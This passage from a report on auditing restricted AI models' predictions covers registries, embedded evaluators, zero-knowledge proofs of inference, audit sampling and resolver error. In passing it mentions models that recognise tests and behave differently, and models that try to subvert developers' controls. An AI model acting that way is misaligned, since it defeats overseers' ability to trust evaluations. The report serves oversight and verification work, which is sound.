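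Weighting has a cost. Suppose a registry has 280 easy questions and 70 hard ones, but users will ask four hard questions for every easy one. Each easy question then gets a weight of 0.25 and each hard one a weight of 4. If w is a question's weight, the effective sample size is:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 350² / 1,137.5 ≈ 108

The registry has lost more than two-thirds of its evidence, so it is much better to collect the right mix from the start.

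Novel questions often have no market price. Specialists' ratings of how predictable each result is could replace it, since the specialists in SciPredict knew fairly well which results they could predict. But a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa.

### Commissioning experiments for the audit

The most direct remedy is to pay laboratories to run new experiments, as the organisers of AIntibody did. The resolver then gets every result, including the failures.

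When outcomes are linked, the auditor needs more experiments. If outcomes within each group of ten experiments had a correlation of 0.2, the auditor would need 980 experiments to get the equivalent of 350 independent predictions. At a hypothetical $500 each, the experiments would cost $490,000. That is a plausible budget for an audit, since SciPredict's questions alone cost $336,000, but many useful experiments cost far more than $500.

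A custodian with its own laboratory could run the experiment first and enter the result as a prediction. Chan raises the same problem for AI evaluations and suggests limiting what the developer knows and how long it has to answer. If an assay takes a week, the question setter could reveal the exact question only a day before the deadline.

Commissioned experiments still have to be quick enough for the audit and safe enough to run. Nobody should make a virus spread more easily to test a model's prediction. An auditor could use a harmless relative of the virus, but would have to assume that the model's skill at predicting the relative carries over to the dangerous virus.

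The auditor can at least test how far that skill extends. The experiments could start with a cell type common in the model's record, then move to a rarer cell type, and then to a different organism. If the scores get worse at each step, users have good reason to distrust the model on dangerous questions that differ even more from that record. Even if the scores don't get worse, the model remains untested on the dangerous questions themselves.

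## Running a registry for a model outsiders cannot use

Most of the schemes described so far eventually publish their predictions. A registry for a restricted model may have to keep some of its questions and predictions secret, as well as the model, so outsiders depend much more on whoever runs it. No such registry seems to exist yet. The closest precedents are agreements from autumn 2026 under which two AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

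### Who should run it

| Operator | What it can see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian | Everything | Failed predictions, repeated attempts, changes of model |
| An evaluator inside the company | Whatever the agreement covers | Anything the custodian keeps outside the agreement or redacts |
| A public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Failures of a model that its own government relies on |
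| A consortium of custodians | Whatever the members agree to share | Failures that embarrass all the members |

A public body can have the legal power to demand entries, which no private evaluator has. That power has little effect if the body rarely uses it, as the FDA's handling of missing trial results shows.

Members of a consortium have a reason to watch their rivals, but they may also agree to judge one another leniently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. A similar approval rule in a registry would let a custodian block a bad score, so before any outcomes arrive,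 the members should agree on what the registry will publish.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to outside evaluation.

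Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions in a few categories. It can also say publicly that a redaction went too far. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

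OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms are narrower:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls; six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

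Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

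None of the announced tasks at either company includes scoring a model's predictions, and some of OpenAI's terms would make that difficult. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so under the same terms the public would never see a restricted model's score. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told Apollo that staff had rerun a question until they liked the answer, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, unless other evidence proved the employee's account.

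Another obstacle is that a six-week engagement would end before most predictions resolved. The evaluator also depends on the company for future access, even if it takes no money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies have given it access and free use of their models.

It would therefore be better to divide the work. An evaluator inside the company could watch the model answer the questions, while a separate body kept the sealed entries and calculated the scores. That body would not need the weights and could finish the audit if the custodian ended the evaluator's contract. The evaluator's job would also be well defined. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' stated safety claims, and "events given 90%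 happen between 85% and 95% of the time" is unusually easy to falsify.

### Proving which model answered

A custodian could register predictions from a better model than the one its customers use, and nobody could tell from the answers alone. As a first step against this, the custodian can publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. But the fingerprint doesn't prove that those weights produced any particular answer.

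CSEP solved this problem by running the earthquake models itself. An evaluator who can run the restricted model could do the same, or use a check that takes less computation, such as *TOPLOC*. This method records a compact fingerprint of the values inside the network while it produces an answer. In tests, the fingerprints detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker has to run the same model to compare the values, so an evaluator inside the company can use the method but the public can't.

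Outsiders need less access if the model runs on secure hardware. The chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and an outsider checks the signature. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that this is available now, but the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious gap for a restricted model, because the custodian usually keeps the chip in its own building.

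A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives three properties such a proof must have: an honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement, nobody can convince the checker of a false one, and the checker learns only that the statement is true. Here the statement is "the model with this fingerprint gave this answer to this question".

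It may seem impossible to check a huge calculation without repeating it, but a classic shortcut shows how it can work. Language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the custodian claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

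A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 75 million multiplications. If C is wrong and the checker draws each number in r from a very large range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge proof applies more elaborate random checks to numbers that the custodian has committed to but not revealed.

Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, a paper from February 2026, reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than running a model normally. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, open-source code that Anthropic built with outside cryptographers. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or part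 of a word).

| | FlashProve on one H100 chip |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| Extra computing | About 72 times the normal amount, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested |

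Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports these figures, which come from Anthropic's own measurements. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) ("Anthropic created a system for checking which AI model wrote a response"). The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code.

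An overhead of 72 times would be ruinous for a busy chatbot, but a registry needs very few proofs. For 350 predictions of 1,024 tokens each:

350 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 3,260 seconds, or 54 minutes

One chip could produce all the proofs in about an hour and a half, including preparation. They would take up 6.6 GB, and an outsider could check them in less than two hours. For a model of this type and size, computing time and storage are no longer good reasons to refuse to provide proofs.

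FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, which may be too few for a scientific question with the results of several earlier experiments attached. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its design. It proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched that version's output at every token. The custodian would have to serve the provable version to customers, or show that it gives nearly the same probabilities as the ordinary version.

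### What the proof leaves out

A valid proof shows that the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, but it doesn't show where the prompt came from. The custodian could ask a specialist for an estimate, write "An expert puts this at 5%; repeat that number" in the prompt, and produce a valid proof that the model answered 5%. It could also try twenty wordings and enter the answer it liked best. The question setter can prevent both by fixing the whole prompt in advance, so that a proof for any other text fails.

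Proving a run is harder when the model uses tools, because the results of a web search or a simulation become part of the prompt. The proof shows that the model received certain search results, but it doesn't show that a search engine returned them. The evaluator could save the results independently or forbid tools during the audit, though a ban would make the audit less like normal use. If the system combines many runs, as LawZero's Predictor can, the custodian also has to prove every run and the step that combines them.

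A proof about one answer also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that could verify the whole process from training data to final answer.

### Drawing questions from real use

An audit of the right model can still mislead if the custodian treats audit questions with special care. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of testing only the finished model.

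The registry can avoid both problems by choosing questions after the model has answered them. Each night, the custodian would seal a numbered log of the day's queries and answers. The next morning, a random number that nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery, would select entries for the audit. If staff had sent 5% of the queries to a different model, a sample of 59 entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

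1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The evaluator could then detect the switch by rerunning the sampled queries on the registered model. To stop the custodian from leaving queries out of the log, the system could give every user a receipt with an entry number to check against the sealed log.

Many real queries will never resolve, because they are vague or nobody runs the experiment. Vivalt could score only about a tenth of the questions in her economics study. At that rate, the registry would need to draw about 3,400 queries to get 350 outcomes. Somebody would also have to rewrite the vague queries as precise questions, and should do it without seeing the model's answers.

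Confidentiality is the bigger problem, because a drug company's query about a compound may reveal what it plans to develop. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"), so even METR, the evaluator with the best access today, couldn't draw this sample.

Asking users for permission would help, but those with the most sensitive questions would be the most likely to refuse. The custodian of a restricted model approves every user, so it can require them to take part in the audit as a condition of access. The evaluator could read the sampled queries on the custodian's premises and send only scores to the registry.

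### Predictions that change what happens

When users act on predictions, some of the outcomes an auditor needs may never be observed. Suppose a laboratory asks about 1,000 compounds and tests only the 200 to which the model gives at least a 70% chance of working. The auditor can check whether those 200 predictions were too high, but not whether the other 800 were too low. To help with this, the laboratory could also test 40 of the 800, chosen at random. If all 40 failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of the 800 would have worked.

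A guardrail creates the same gap, because when it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm. The record will show some of the dangerous actions it allowed, but not which of the blocked actions were safe. To find out, evaluators would have to replay a random sample of the blocked actions in a simulation.

Publishing a prediction can also change its outcome. Say that patients are less willing to join a clinical trial when they hear that it may fail to recruit enough people. If p is the published probability of successful recruitment, suppose the true probability becomes:

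q = 0.3 + 0.5p

Suppose publishing a forecast p changes the event's true probability to q = 0.3 + 0.5p. Only a forecast of 60% is then accurate, because p = 0.6 gives q = 0.6. But the expected Brier score, p² − 2pq + q, simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, and lower scores are better. The accurate forecast of 60% scores 0.24, while a forecast of 100% raises the true probability to 80% and scores 0.20. The score therefore rewards exaggeration unless the prediction stays sealed.

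### What the registry can publish

A hazardous prediction remains hazardous after the outcome is known. If a model correctly predicts which of 50 mutations would help a virus spread, its answers are a shortlist for anyone who wants to make the virus more dangerous, and even the questions alone may reveal too much.

| What the registry releases | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
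|---|---|---|
| Every entry, after its outcome | The seals, the outcomes, the scores and the baseline | That the questions resemble normal use |
| Harmless entries only | The same things for the released entries, and the number withheld | Outcomes and scores for the hazardous entries |
| Scores and counts only | Whether the figures add up and match the number of sealed entries | The predictions, the outcomes and the resolver's work |

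Releasing every registry entry is the best choice for a model restricted for commercial reasons. For a dangerous model, releasing only the harmless entries keeps much of the benefit, as long as the custodian can't hide the model's failed predictions by relabeling them as hazardous. Someone other than the custodian should therefore decide which entries are hazardous before the outcomes are known.

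The registry should also publish an overall score that includes the withheld entries. Suppose it releases 450 of 500 entries, with a Brier score of 0.15, and reports 0.16 for all 500. Outsiders can then work out the average for the hidden 50:

(500 × 0.16 − 450 × 0.15) / 50 = 0.25

That is the same as stating 50% every time, so the model may be useless on exactly the questions that outsiders can't see.

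If the registry can release only scores and counts, a zero-knowledge proof could show that it calculated them correctly from the sealed entries. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) demonstrated a related method that lets a developer prove a hidden model's test scores and lets users later check that an answer comes from the same weights. It tested models no larger than small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Such a proof can't show whether the resolver recorded the right outcomes.

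Even total scores can reveal an individual prediction. If the score for predictions made with 90% confidence rises from 40 correct out of 44 to 41 out of 45 the day after a laboratory finishes an experiment, anyone who knows about the experiment can guess what the model predicted. The registry should therefore update its scores in large batches.

### When the resolver makes mistakes

Scoring can go wrong in several ways, as it did at World Monitor, the forecasting site that voided most of its early entries. Habib (2026), in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, published a Brier score of 0.202 for 32 AI forecasts in July and promised that nobody could edit a forecast afterwards. On 7 October, he added a notice withdrawing the figures. An audit had found that the scorer recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and used a later probability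 than the one first published to score others.

Using a later probability can change a score a lot. If a forecast falls from 60% to 20% shortly before the deadline and the event doesn't happen, the penalty drops from 0.36 to 0.04. Double counting makes the sample look larger than it is, though it doesn't necessarily improve the model's score.

An outsider with only the scores and counts would probably have missed all this. Habib's table gave the number of forecasts in each probability range, the average forecast and the share that came true. Recalculating the Brier score from those figures gives about 0.21, and rounding and the spread within each range could explain the difference from the published 0.202. The figures were consistent with each other even though the outcomes behind them were unreliable. To his credit, Habib left the old figures visible beside the correction.

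A registry can prevent these errors by giving each entry a unique number, scoring only the sealed probability, and storing a copy of the evidence for every outcome. Even so, the resolver will sometimes be wrong. If it records a fraction e of the outcomes incorrectly, at random, and events really happen with frequency h, the observed frequency is:

h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e

If the resolver misjudges 5% of cases, events that happen 90% of the time will appear to happen 86% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated model will look slightly overconfident. The relative error is much larger for small probabilities. If a guardrail correctly puts the risk of harm at 1 in 10,000 and the resolver misjudges 1% of cases, harm will appear to occur about 1% of the time, and the guardrail's estimate will look about 100 times too low.

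Several resolvers can reduce the error rate if they work separately and don't see the predictions. With three resolvers who each make mistakes 5% of the time, a majority vote is wrong in about 0.7% of cases if their mistakes are independent. They won't be independent if all three rely on the same faulty laboratory report. For tests of very small risks, even 0.7% is far too high, so the resolvers should recheck the original evidence for every recorded harm and for a random sample of the cases recorded as harmless.
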